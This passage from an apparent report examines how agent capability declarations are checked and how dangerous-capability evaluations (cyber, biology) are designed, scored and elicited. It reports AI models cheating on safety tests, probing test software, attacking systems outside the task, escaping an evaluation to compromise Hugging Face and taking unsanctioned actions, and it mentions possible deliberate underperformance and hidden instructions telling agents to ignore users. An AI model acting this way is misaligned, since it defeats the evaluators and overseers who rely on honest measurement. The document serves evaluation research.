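With either method, a clean result does not show that the declaration is complete. Meng and colleagues' detector reports a behaviour as undeclared only after searching every relevant part of the declaration. Otherwise, it records the answer as unknown and reports nothing. When they removed this requirement, false alarms rose from 278 to 5,039. Because of the requirement, a skill with no findings may be consistent with its declaration, or the detector may have been unable to decide.

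The same detector is much better at identifying skills that contain a mismatch than at locating the mismatch. In a test set of 633, it caught 89% of the inconsistent skills, and 87% of its alarms were correct. But it located only 58% of the individual mismatches, and someone correcting a declaration needs to know where they are.

### Carelessness and malice

Most mismatches look like poor documentation. In *From Docs to Descriptions*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) examined the descriptions of 10,831 MCP servers and found 3,449 that gave the wrong meaning for an input and 3,093 that didn't explain what a tool returns. They attribute this to a "code-first, description-last" habit, in which a developer adds a feature and nobody updates the description.

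Wu, Li and Liu classified 163,754 mismatches by apparent intent, using fixed rules for the clear cases and a language model for the rest. They attributed 81% to oversight and 19% to an adversary. These figures are rough because nobody checked whether the intent labels were correct, and the 81% includes about 8,000 mismatches that the classifier labeled ambiguous.

The differences between kinds of capability are more useful to a reviewer. The classifier labelled about 10% of undeclared file operations as adversarial, compared with 56% of undeclared uses of credentials and 96% of undeclared instructions meant to manipulate the agent. Undeclared file access is probably an oversight, but a hidden instruction to ignore the user rarely has an innocent explanation.

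Detecting malice directly is harder than it looks from overall test scores. Wu, Li and Liu's detector caught 93% of the 404 malicious skills in a test set and wrongly flagged 2.2% of the harmless ones. But the researchers had generated 360 of those malicious skills using published attack methods. The detector caught 28 of the 44 that came from real marketplaces.

A declaration that omits a connection is inaccurate whether the developer forgot to mention the connection or hid it. A search for malice would overlook many consequential capabilities. Pandey and colleagues' scanner judged 5.4% of listings malicious or suspicious, while 70% had at least one consequential capability. Four in five of the listings with the highest exposure had a benign verdict. Intent matters more for deciding how to respond, because a careless developer needs to correct the declaration, while a malicious one should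 lose the listing.

### What the check can and can't support

Comparing the declaration with code and permissions is one of the few checks that can support a claim that an agent lacks a capability. Suppose the accounts agent has three tools, each with short code that does one narrow task, and a database account that can't write. If none of the tools can make a payment and the agent holds no bank credentials, a reviewer has good reason to believe it can't pay anyone directly, however well or badly anyone prompted the model. The reviewer loses that reason once the agent has a shell or a web browser, because the code of such a tool doesn't determine what the agent will do with it. Reading tools one at a time also misses tools that are harmless alone but dangerous together, which a later section covers.

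The reviewer also needs the code. Shi and colleagues worked from the published source of Python servers, but many tools pass their input to a service on someone else's computer. The code of the supplier look-up shows that a request goes to the company register, but not whether the register stores or sells the search text. Some detectors, such as Wu, Li and Liu's, record that data is sent over the network but not where it goes, so they can't distinguish a skill that contacts its own maker's service from one that sends data to a thief. Static analysis can also miss code that assembles its commands while running or that the author has deliberately scrambled.

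A reviewer who reads plain-language instructions can only predict what a particular agent will do with them. Python code does much the same thing on any machine, but the effect of an instruction such as "gather enough context" depends on how the model interprets it. Wu, Wang and colleagues saw some of this variation when they rewrote 95 over-privileged skills to restrict 279 actions and gave the same rewritten text to four commercial agents. Between 27 and 38 of the actions still occurred, depending on the agent.

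The comparison also doesn't show what the model itself can do. A tool that runs shell commands may have only a few lines of code. That code, and an accurate declaration of the tool, would be the same whether the model using it can barely list the files in a folder or can find and exploit an unknown flaw in the company's bank software. To learn how capable the model is, someone has to give the agent hard tasks and see how far it gets.

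## How dangerous-capability evaluations test for absence

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model or agent can do something that would enable severe harm, such as breaking into a well-protected computer system. The makers of the most capable models run these evaluations before release, and some governments and specialist firms run their own. The accounts agent's developer could hardly repeat these evaluations, so any claim in the declaration about what the underlying model can't do depends on them.

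In 2024, Phuong, Aitchison and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, one of the first broad sets of such tests. They tested Gemini 1.0 models for persuasion and deception, cybersecurity, spreading copies of themselves, and reasoning about themselves. They found early warning signs but no strong dangerous capabilities.

Models have since become far more capable. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, can find and exploit unknown flaws in a current web browser without human guidance, so OpenAI's evaluation for autonomous cyber-attack found that the capability was present. The evaluation followed the same steps as one that finds a capability absent, and at several of those steps a slightly weaker test would have missed the capability.

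*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) outlines the process. Evaluators work out how the model could cause harm, design proxy tasks that stand in for the harmful ones, and try to get the model to do them. If it succeeds, they hold back its release or take other action. If it fails, they conclude that it probably lacks the dangerous capability. In practice, an evaluation also needs a threshold, a scoring rule and a safety margin, and the choice of each can change the conclusion.

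### The threat model and the threshold

A threat model is an account of who might cause harm and how. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the cyber scenarios are a self-spreading attack on a widely used system, disruption of industrial controls or other critical infrastructure, and an intrusion into international financial systems that costs billions of dollars. For each scenario, OpenAI considers how much the model would reduce the skill, time, money or effort an attack takes. It considers both people misusing the model and the model attacking without anyone's permission.

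The capability threshold specifies how much ability would call for stronger protection. OpenAI's two thresholds are High and, above it, Critical. In cybersecurity, a model reaches Critical if it meets either of these conditions:

- It can find previously unknown flaws, of all severity levels, in many hardened real-world critical systems and build working exploits for them, without human help.
- It can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a broad goal.

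Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI doesn't deploy a model that has reached the High capability threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. A model that reaches the Critical threshold also needs safeguards during development.

The conditions don't specify how many systems count as "many" or how hardened they must be, so no benchmark score can settle whether a model has crossed the threshold. Evaluators have to judge how closely their tests resemble those conditions.

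### Proxy tasks

Evaluators can't let a model loose on a real bank, so they use proxy tasks of four main types.

| Type of test | How it works | What a failure leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Question set | The model answers many questions and software marks them | The model might find the answers with a search tool |
| Agent task | An agent works on one contained problem, such as exploiting a known flaw | The agent might cause the same harm by another route |
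| Cyber range | An agent attacks a simulated network through a chain of steps | One hard step can hide skill at all the later ones |
| Human uplift trial | Testers compare people who have the model's help with people who don't | Other people might get more out of the model |

Uplift trials matter most where a person would do the dangerous work. OpenAI has used them in biology to learn whether a novice with a model could succeed in a laboratory. For autonomous attacks, evaluators rely on agent tasks and cyber ranges.

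OpenAI ran six automated cyber benchmarks on Astra. One of them, ExploitBench, uses 41 known flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. For each flaw, the agent receives the source code, a description of the flaw and the patch that fixed it, and tries to build an attack. Astra scored 100%. It also solved 10 of the 22 challenges in Sandbox Bench, an internal benchmark that tests whether an agent can break through software like that in OpenAI's own systems. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved one. OpenAI's security experts then had Astra attack a real browser and a real operating-system kernel in a laboratory. This test is much closer to the wording of the Critical threshold than any benchmark.

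The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a similar mixture. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes two cyber ranges and 95 narrow tasks in four tiers of difficulty. One range, "The Last Ones", is a 32-step intrusion into a corporate network, and the other, "Cooling Tower", simulates an industrial control system. GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones" in two of ten attempts and never completed "Cooling Tower". AISI acknowledges that its ranges have no active defenders or defensive tools and that agents are not penalized for setting off alerts. Success on a range is therefore weaker evidence of danger than success against a defended network would be.

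### Elicitation and scoring

In the expert-led tests, Astra ran in OpenAI's standard coding scaffold with web access and up to 64 subagents. The experts could supervise it for safety but could not offer ideas, because the threshold concerns what the model can do alone. Astra had a working attack on the browser after 29 hours. The experts then noticed that the build it had attacked lacked some of the protections in the public version, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. On the operating system, Astra turned an ordinary user's access into full control in less than 12 hours.

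A tester who had stopped the browser test after a day would have recorded a failure. OpenAI therefore describes all its results as a lower bound, and lists better prompts, further training, longer runs and other scaffolds as ways to improve them.

Refusals also make a model look less capable. Declining to answer a dangerous question reflects a model's propensity, but an automated grader marks it as a wrong answer. For its tests of the most sensitive biology, OpenAI therefore uses a "helpful-only" version of the model, which largely lacks the training to refuse. On other tests, it counts each refusal as if the model had answered correctly.

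The way refusals are scored can change whether a test supports a claim of absence. For one set of 60 biology questions, OpenAI had set an indicative threshold of 80%, based on experts' answers. Astra answered 38 correctly, or 63%, which would have supported a claim of absence. But it declined to fully answer another 16, and OpenAI's adjusted score, which counts those as correct, is 90%. SecureBio, a nonprofit that also tested Astra, leaves refused questions out of its scores, which would give 38 out of 44 here, or 86%. OpenAI calls its adjusted score a "conservative upper bound", but it allows only for refusals. A better prompt might still turn some of the wrong answers into right ones.

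The number of attempts matters too. On ExploitBench, Astra had five attempts at each flaw and earned full marks for it if any one attempt succeeded completely. Counting the best attempt suits a claim that a capability is absent, because an attacker may only need to succeed once.

### The safety margin and the decision

A score just below a threshold is poor evidence of absence if the score is a lower bound, so evaluators leave a safety margin. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of 2025, for example, a model could go without stronger safeguards only if its capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. The margin needed depends on the size of the elicitation gap, which nobody knows.

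For some biology tests, OpenAI uses the 80th-percentile score among human experts as its indicative threshold. Harder tests of biological design have no such human score. OpenAI set three of the four thresholds for these tests after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and calls its approach preliminary.

OpenAI took precautions with Astra before it was sure that the model's cyber capability had reached the Critical level. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 7 August, reported that early results were strong enough that the company could not rule out that level. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet tighter security requirements, and had software monitor every use of Astra as an agent. After more tests, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, that the model did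 meet the Critical threshold. It released Astra two days later, having judged that its safeguards reduced the risk enough.

### The assumptions behind a claim of absence

Suppose Astra had failed these tests and OpenAI had declared it incapable of autonomous attacks on hardened systems. According to Barnett and Thiergart, that claim would be justified only if three assumptions held: the evaluators had considered every relevant threat, the proxy tasks were necessary steps towards the real harm, and the elicitation was adequate.

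Evaluators can more easily justify a claim to have covered all the threats for misuse than for autonomous action. To rule out misuse, they have to think of everything a malicious person would, which is hard but conceivable with enough expert help. A model acting on its own might notice a route that no human has considered. For instance, the models that escaped from OpenAI's test and compromised Hugging Face were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark of software exploits. A threat model limited to criminals using the released product would have missed that incident, because the harm occurred during the evaluation.

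Coverage is also a problem for less severe harms. The model's maker tests for catastrophic capabilities, not for the ability to alter one supplier's bank details. Even if those tests find no dangerous cyber-attack capability, the accounts agent's developer can't infer that the agent is unable to do something so simple.

Proxy tasks are not always necessary steps toward a dangerous capability, as a test of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview showed this spring. The model could not complete the Cooling Tower range, but AISI warned that this didn't necessarily show it was bad at attacking industrial systems, because it had got stuck in the range's ordinary office-IT sections and never reached the industrial part. An attacker with a stolen password for the industrial network could skip those sections. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports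 that a newer version of the model completed the range in three of ten attempts about a month later.

ExploitGym's scoring has a similar weakness. A judging program rejects any attack that doesn't use the intended flaw. This is a fair way to measure skill at exploiting particular flaws, but it can make a dangerous agent look safe, because an attack through a different bug earns no credit even though it would harm a victim just as much.

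Adequate elicitation is the hardest of the three to establish. The security firm Irregular tested Astra on 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, but none of the seven "Elite" challenges, and it did not successfully attack any fully hardened target. OpenAI's own experts, however, saw it break into a hardened browser. The targets and test conditions differed, so the results don't contradict each other. But a developer with only Irregular's results could have declared in good faith that Astra can't attack hardened systems.

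For misuse, Barnett and Thiergart hold that evaluators must elicit at least as much capability from the model as an attacker could. Evaluators have some advantages, such as access to helpful-only versions and the ability to train the model further. For harm that a model causes on its own initiative, evaluators would have to get close to the true limit of its abilities, and Barnett and Thiergart know of no way to show that anyone has done so. The model might also underperform on purpose, which a later section covers.

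They propose that regulators require developers to publish and justify these assumptions, and to stop development if the justification is inadequate. They also argue that nobody can currently justify some of the assumptions, so applying the proposal literally would stop a great deal of development. A more modest option is to attach the assumptions to the declaration, where readers can challenge them. In November 2024, AISI published a template along these lines for a structured argument that a system lacks offensive cyber capabilities.

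### What the EU Code of Practice requires

The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary way for makers of the most advanced models to comply with the AI Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission's enforcement of the underlying rules was due to begin on 2 August 2026. In Appendix 3 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, companies that sign the Code commit to:

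- run evaluations whose results are valid and reproducible
- use state-of-the-art elicitation that at least matches what relevant attackers could manage, and test the model with scaffolds and tools like those it will have in use
- test how well safeguards hold up under attack
- give qualified evaluators enough computing power, access to the version with the fewest safeguards, and enough time (at least 20 business days for most risks and methods)
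- bring in independent outside evaluators, unless the model is no riskier than one that has already passed, or a proper search finds nobody suitable

The elicitation duty is the most useful of these for agents, because a company has to consider the scaffold and tools that its model will have. The evaluation budget also has to cover a search for software bugs and refusals that lowered the scores. But the chapter applies only to models, not to the systems that others build with them. The maker of the accounts agent's model should test the model in the kinds of agent it expects, but the chapter does not require the agent's developer to test anything.

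Under the chapter, a company also almost always has to claim that its model lacks some capability. For each main type of risk, it must define tiers of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached, and add a higher tier if the model reaches the top one. The company must report to the EU's AI Office why the risks are acceptable, what safety margin it used, and under which foreseeable conditions its reasoning would no longer hold. It must also supply five randomly chosen samples from each relevant evaluation. The public may see only a summary of the report.

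CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggested in 2025 that the Code might become a minimum standard that shapes expectations elsewhere. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* shows some sign of this, since its headings follow the Code's steps and four main risks.

In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced technology, compared what eight companies had reported about elicitation with the Code's requirement. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each described several methods. Google DeepMind reported giving Gemini 2.5 Pro between 10 and 50 attempts at its cyber tests. OpenAI reported up to 12 attempts for GPT-5 on some cyber tests, and mentioned custom training and scaffolds but didn't say which tests they applied to. The institute's entry for Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba was "Not Mentioned".

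That entry describes what the companies published, which may not match the testing they did, and it is now a year old. A list of methods also doesn't show that anyone used them well. But if a model report doesn't describe elicitation, readers can't tell whether the model lacks a capability or the evaluators didn't try hard to elicit it.

### Whether the reports support their conclusions

Critics argued in 2025 that even the three more open companies often failed to explain why their results implied safety. OpenAI's o3 model matched or beat human experts on most of its published biology tests, but the company rated it below the High threshold without explaining which results would have put it above. Google DeepMind and Anthropic also did not explain how some scores led to their conclusions.

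The critics also pointed to re-runs that produced much higher scores:

- GPT-4 Turbo's jump from 5% to 100%, which Barnett and Thiergart also cite, was on a benchmark made by Meta.
- On part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic got a score of 0.21 from its Claude Sonnet 3.6. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates models, had already got 0.51 from the same model.
- Google DeepMind first reported about 0.15 on an AI research test, and about 0.72 after it recalculated the score to allow several attempts.

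The critics picked these cases to illustrate poor elicitation, so the cases don't show how large the error usually is. The higher score showed that the original 5% was almost no evidence that GPT-4 Turbo lacked the skill, but it didn't show that the model was dangerously good at hacking.

One possible defence is that a full explanation would help attackers. OpenAI gives this reason for showing its detailed biological scenarios only to selected outsiders. That can justify secrecy about a pathogen, but hardly about the score at which a company would change its mind. Anthropic has conceded part of the problem by acknowledging a "zone of ambiguity" around capability thresholds, as *Anthropic revises AI safety policy with risk reports* recounts.

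Anthropic's policy has changed accordingly. In the first version, Anthropic promised to pause if a model was about to reach the next capability level before the matching safeguards were ready. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* dates the substantial rewrite to 24 February 2026. The new version lists capability thresholds in a table of industry-wide recommendations. Anthropic also publishes Risk Reports. It says that its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, has been able to request outside review of these reports since April.

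OpenAI's report on Astra answers some of the criticism. For each biology test, the company gives a threshold and explains where it came from. For the four tests for the High level, it reports scores with and without the adjustment for refusals. It also explains why it is retiring two tests. In one, models had to pick out the working proteins from groups of five without being told how many there were. Some versions inferred the number from a label in the test software containing the phrase "single_true".

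The report gives weaker support for its main claim of absence outside biology, that Astra is below High in AI self-improvement. In one test, Astra scored 78% at finding the causes of 41 real bugs in OpenAI's research experiments, each of which had taken researchers hours or days. In the report, OpenAI describes this score as below its indicative threshold for High but doesn't state the threshold or explain how it was chosen, so readers can't tell how close Astra came to it.

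### When models cheat on the tests

Tests can also make a model look more capable than it is. In AISI's cyber tests, a model has to find a "flag", a hidden string of characters, by breaking into a simulated system within set rules. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) used a language model to read the records of test runs and mark any action that broke the rules or went outside the task.

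The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five models in the study tried to cheat, GPT-5.4 in 14.1% of cases. Models searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems that weren't part of the test, and probed the test software for the answer. In one test that AISI had accidentally made impossible to solve, the model wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's infrastructure, which set off a security alert.

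More capable models didn't consistently cheat more often, so AISI attributes the differences in cheating largely to how companies train the models. Asking a model about its conduct doesn't help much. When AISI asked, models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating.

AISI checks run records by hand before publishing results and believes that no attempt to cheat has produced a published score, though it can't rule out cheating that nobody noticed. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) searched its past tests and found cases where models had cheated successfully, including by looking up walkthroughs online. Cheating also significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

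An evaluator who finds that a model cheated has to decide how to score the run. Counting it as a success overstates the capability, but counting it as a failure may understate it, because the model might have solved the task properly if the shortcut had been closed. For a claim of absence, it is best to treat the run as missing and repeat it with the shortcut removed. The cheat is also evidence of a different capability, such as the ability to break into a grading server.

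Memory can inflate a score without any rule-breaking. In one ExploitBench task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then took control of the program using a different published flaw it recalled from training. OpenAI therefore built a second version of the benchmark from 20 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

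Preventing cheating can conflict with good elicitation. The current version of ExploitGym runs offline and doesn't let agents install software, which blocks many shortcuts but also removes tools that a real attacker would have. In some of its tests, AISI instead gives models access to the open internet and turns off some safety filters. This makes the tests more realistic, but it also lets a capable agent do more harm during them. AISI's *Incident Report* describes one such test in July 2026, in which agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

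### Presuming that a capability is present

Failing a test doesn't prove that a model lacks a dangerous capability, so developers increasingly assume the capability is present until they can rule it out. In December 2025, OpenAI was planning as though each new model could reach the High level in cybersecurity, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). It likewise treats Astra as High in biology. Astra passed the indicative threshold on three of four tests, two of which may have become too easy to be informative, and OpenAI accepts that laboratory trials with people might eventually change its conclusion.

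A simple comparison of costs explains the policy. Let p be the chance that the model has the capability despite the test results, H the harm that safeguards would prevent if it does, and C the cost of the safeguards. Presuming the capability present is cheaper on average when pH > C, or equivalently when

p > C/H

If the harm from a capability would be a thousand times the burden of guarding against it, a 0.1% chance that the model has it is enough to justify the precautions. No current evaluation can justify 99.9% confidence that a model lacks an ability, given the assumptions involved. It therefore seems right to presume that catastrophic capabilities are present. That presumption would be excessive for the accounts agent's ability to draft a rude email, because the harm is small and a clerk reads every draft.

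The Astra case supports the policy. OpenAI tightened its controls more than three weeks before it had enough evidence to conclude that the model was at the Critical level. If it had waited, a Critical-level model would have spent those weeks under weaker security.

The presumption has drawbacks, however. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release, and warned that the new safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work by people defending computer systems. Those users' work would be disrupted even if the presumption turned out to be wrong.

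The policy also makes safety depend more on the safeguards. In 2025, Axios described Critical as the level at which a model is unsafe to release publicly. Nine months later, OpenAI released a model at that level because it judged its protections sufficient. If those protections fail, having correctly presumed that the model has the capability does little to limit the harm.

The presumption only moves claims of absence up a level. OpenAI presumes that Astra is High in biology, but it still has to argue that the model isn't Critical. That argument depends on four design tests. Astra scored below the threshold on all four, though it came fairly close on one, with 0.53 against a threshold of 0.60. The tests use proxies, such as predicting how mutations affect a harmless human protein, and OpenAI expects to change the methods and thresholds as it learns more.

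For readers of a declaration, a capability that the developer presumes an agent has is different from one the developer has observed. OpenAI could only presume that Astra had the capability on 7 August, but had observed it by 1 September. None of the machine-readable formats described earlier has a value for a capability that testers have neither demonstrated nor ruled out. Van Bussel's `none` would be false, and leaving the capability off the list would suggest that nobody had tested for it.

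## How prompts, scaffolds and compute change the measured result

A model's weights are the numbers that training sets. They stay the same while people use the model, but the same weights can produce very different test scores. The tester chooses the prompt, the scaffold, the token budget, the way the agent copes with a long history, the number of attempts, and whether the agent learns that an answer was wrong. A developer who writes "cannot" after a failed test is making a claim about all these choices as well as about the model. (Further training can also raise a score, but it changes the weights, and the next section deals with it.)

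### Prompts and settings

Changing the prompt doesn't always improve a model's score. In *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), several governments' AI institutes jointly tested two unnamed, openly released models on hacking exercises. On a set of 79 exercises called InterCode, "Model E" succeeded in 67.5% of attempts with the ordinary prompt, and in 62% and 63% with two more elaborate prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning. "Model F" succeeded in 56.5% of attempts with the ordinary prompt, and in 55.6% and 50.8% with the other two. A statistical analysis of all the runs found no significant effect from the prompt.

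Temperature controls how random a model's output is. When the testers raised it from 0.55 to 1.15, Model E tried more than twice as many different commands on InterCode, but its average score fell by 39%. The change had little effect on Model F, perhaps because its other settings already limited the randomness.

These results show that more elaborate instructions can lower a score, so a tester can't assume that the longest prompt gives the best elicitation. They don't show that prompts are unimportant, because the testers compared only two alternatives with the ordinary prompt, and a third might have done better.

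Some failures were mostly due to the test rather than the model. The instructions for one exercise called a file "encrypt.txt" when its name was "encrypt.py", which caused four out of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of faults in the test environment, such as missing files or timeouts, in 40% of Model F's failures and 13% of Model E's. A stronger model might have worked around these faults. If a tester had recorded these failures as missing capabilities without reading the transcripts, the results would have partly reflected the quality of the test.

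### Scaffolds

The 28-point difference between scaffolds mentioned in the first section comes from a comparison that Starace planned and registered in advance. The three scaffolds worked as follows:

- ReAct, the standard loop, in which the model alternates between reasoning and using tools.
- Planner-actor-rater, in which the same model plays three roles. It writes a plan, carries it out, then judges the answer and either accepts it or asks for more work.
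- Planner-then-executor, in which the model writes a full plan without tools and then follows it with them.

Each of five models attempted 139 GAIA questions three times under each scaffold. The table gives the accuracy on the 86 harder questions. A software defect stopped many runs of the three Claude models. The main figures count those runs as failures, and the last column excludes them.

| Model | ReAct | Planner-actor-rater | Planner-then-executor | Gap | Gap without defective runs |
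| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31% | 43% | 22% | 20 points | 26 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52% | 62% | 60% | 10 points | 22 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% | 70% | 66% | 14 points | 28 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69% | 75% | 86% | 17 points | 17 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 78% | 82% | 6 points | 6 points |

No scaffold was best for every model. The planner-then-executor scaffold gave Gemini its highest score and Haiku its lowest. A tester who chose it for Gemini and reused it for Haiku would have badly underestimated Haiku.

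Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold. With the defective runs excluded, this held for the Claude models on the easier questions, where the gap shrank from 25 points for Haiku to 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. The prediction failed on the harder questions, where Opus had the largest gap. A developer therefore can't skip trying other scaffolds just because the model is strong.

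The comparison is confounded because ReAct had a web browser, whereas the other two scaffolds had a search tool and a text editor. That may account for much of Opus's gap, because its scores under the two scaffolds with identical tools differ by only 4 points. Haiku's 20-point difference and Gemini's 11-point difference between those two scaffolds are cleaner evidence of a scaffold effect. Starace also switched off every model's reasoning mode to save money. A separate planning step may help less when a model already reasons at length before it acts.

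A scaffold also determines which tools the model can call, but removing a tool may reduce the model's capabilities less than expected. The institutes in the joint exercise removed either the Python tool or the command-line tool from their scaffold but left both programs installed on the machine. The models often worked around the missing tool, for example by starting Python from the command line. Seah and colleagues report that success declined only slightly, although the models used far more tokens. A declaration that an agent cannot run Python could be wrong for the same reason if it is based on Python being missing from the tool list.

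### Token budgets

A large token budget can allow surprisingly few steps, because the scaffold sends the model the run's history with every call, and evaluators usually count both the tokens the model reads and those it writes. If the history is 100,000 tokens long, 10 million tokens are enough for only about 100 more steps.

McFadyen and colleagues, at AISI, made the broadest measurement so far of how larger budgets change results. Their main experiment tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks: command-line tasks (TerminalBench), software engineering (SWE-Bench Pro), expert-level mathematics (FrontierMath), medical conversations (HealthBench) and expert questions from many fields (Humanity's Last Exam). They added earlier AISI data from 71 short hacking tasks and "The Last Ones", the simulated 32-step intrusion described in the previous section. With these data, the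 study covered 12 models released between April 2025 and April 2026. Each model attempted each task five times under each condition.

They reported a curve instead of a single score. For each run, let κ be the number of tokens the model had used when it first reached its best score s, which for most benchmarks is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The score at a budget of t tokens is the average over all N runs, counting only runs that had reached their best score by then:

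S(t) = (1/N) Σ sᵢ · 1(κᵢ ≤ t)

The last term is 1 if κᵢ is at most t, and 0 otherwise. One set of long runs is enough to draw the whole curve, because a run that first succeeded after 3 million tokens counts as a failure at every smaller budget.

The next table compares the largest budget in the usual range with the largest budget tested. The last column shows the gain for each tenfold increase in tokens, calculated from the other columns.

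| Benchmark | Usual budget | Largest tested | Average gain | Gain per tenfold increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points | 11.7 points |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points | about 9 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points | about 6 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points | about 1 point |
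| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points | about 0.1 points |

McFadyen and colleagues describe the gain on TerminalBench as modest, and so it is in absolute terms. But the budget there grew by little more than a third. For each tenfold increase the score was rising almost as fast as on FrontierMath, and all six models were still improving when the tokens ran out. (FrontierMath contributed only 12 tasks, so its figures are rough.)

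A model's score curve counted as flat if, over the last doubling of the token budget, it was rising by less than one point per tenfold increase in tokens. On HealthBench, every model's curve was flat within the usual 16,000 tokens. On SWE-Bench Pro and Humanity's Last Exam, only some curves were flat. On the short hacking tasks, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens.

On the range "The Last Ones", which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours, token budgets went up to 100 million. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no tested model completed the range with fewer than 30 million tokens. In McFadyen and colleagues' data, three of the five models were still improving at 100 million. The other two had levelled off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 probably because it had reached the limit of its ability and Claude Mythos Preview probably because it already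 completed most of the steps.

### Context compaction

A model's context window limits how much text it can read at once. Without some way to shorten the history, a long run ends when the window is full, even if there are tokens left in the budget. Compaction replaces the older part of the history with a summary that the model writes. McFadyen and colleagues triggered it at 130,000 tokens, about two-thirds of the smallest window among their models. They used it throughout the main experiment, so the results don't show how much of the gain came from compaction.

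A summary can also omit something the agent needs, which is how the defect in Starace's comparison began. Compaction had removed earlier tool calls that contained web addresses. Anthropic's page-fetching tool then rejected those addresses because they no longer appeared in the conversation, and the resulting error message ended the run. This happened in 314 cases, all under the two scaffolds with a planning step. It probably affected long runs more often than short ones, and long runs tend to be on hard questions. If so, excluding the failed runs makes those scaffolds look better than they are, and the true gap for Opus is between 14 and 28 points.

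### Repeated attempts and feedback

An agent can get more attempts by submitting another answer within the same run or by starting a new run. McFadyen and colleagues allowed up to 999 submissions in a run and counted the run as a success if any was correct. Compared with the first submission alone, this raised scores on all five benchmarks in the main experiment, by 6 points on FrontierMath to 17 on Humanity's Last Exam. Most of the gain came within three or four submissions on FrontierMath, HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro, and within 12 or 13 on Humanity's Last Exam.

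In half of the runs, the model received only confirmation that each answer had been saved. In the other half, it received feedback on whether the answer was right or, on HealthBench, how many points it had earned. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submission added 25 points with feedback and 9 without. Feedback also produced a small but significant improvement on SWE-Bench Pro, but had no significant effect on eventual success on the other three benchmarks.

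A test should give an agent the same kind of feedback it would get in use. An accounts agent that tries to change a supplier's bank details learns from the database's reply whether the change went through, so a test that hides the reply would understate what the agent can do. A model that gives a medical opinion isn't told immediately whether it was right, so a test of medical opinions shouldn't provide that feedback.

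Counting any correct submission as a success can also make an agent look more useful than it is. When McFadyen and colleagues scored only the first or last answer in the runs without feedback, success rates fell on most benchmarks. On HealthBench, models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. A buyer who wants reliable advice should look at the final answer, but a test of the claim that an agent lacks a capability should count any correct submission.

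Splitting a budget among several fresh runs helps most on questions that need no tools. McFadyen and colleagues calculated the effect of splitting the largest budget for each benchmark among ten separate runs and counting a task as solved if any run solved it. The success rate rose from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam, but only from 67% to 70% on SWE-Bench Pro. On FrontierMath, three of the newest models did worse with ten short runs than with one long one. A tester who splits a fixed budget among too many runs can therefore lower the score, because each run is too short to reach the hard part of the task.

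### Why fixed budgets understate newer models more

A test with a fixed compute budget underestimates a model's ability more if the model's score is still rising when the budget runs out. On FrontierMath, the scores of the two oldest models leveled off early, while those of later models generally kept rising. Testing every model with the same small budget therefore makes the gap between older and newer models look smaller than it is.

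McFadyen and colleagues split the improvement between model generations into three parts. Newer models solved more tasks on all six benchmarks with enough tasks to compare, solved them more consistently on five, and used fewer tokens per solved task on four. Most of the progress therefore came from solving harder tasks and solving tasks more reliably, and hard tasks often need long runs.

AISI's estimates of time horizons also rise with the token budget. An 80% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would need, at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For one recent model on AISI's hacking tasks, the horizon rose from about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens to about four hours with 50 million. For the best models it rose from roughly two hours to 14, and the trend over the past year was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. The 14-hour estimate is an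 extrapolation, because the longest task in the suite takes 12 hours. Newer models did worse than their predecessors on 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite.

AISI nevertheless kept the limit of 2.5 million tokens for its long-running trend. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that without a limit, the latest models succeed so often that nobody can calculate their horizons. A small token budget is reasonable for comparing models over time, but a score measured that way is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability.

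### How many tokens a task needs

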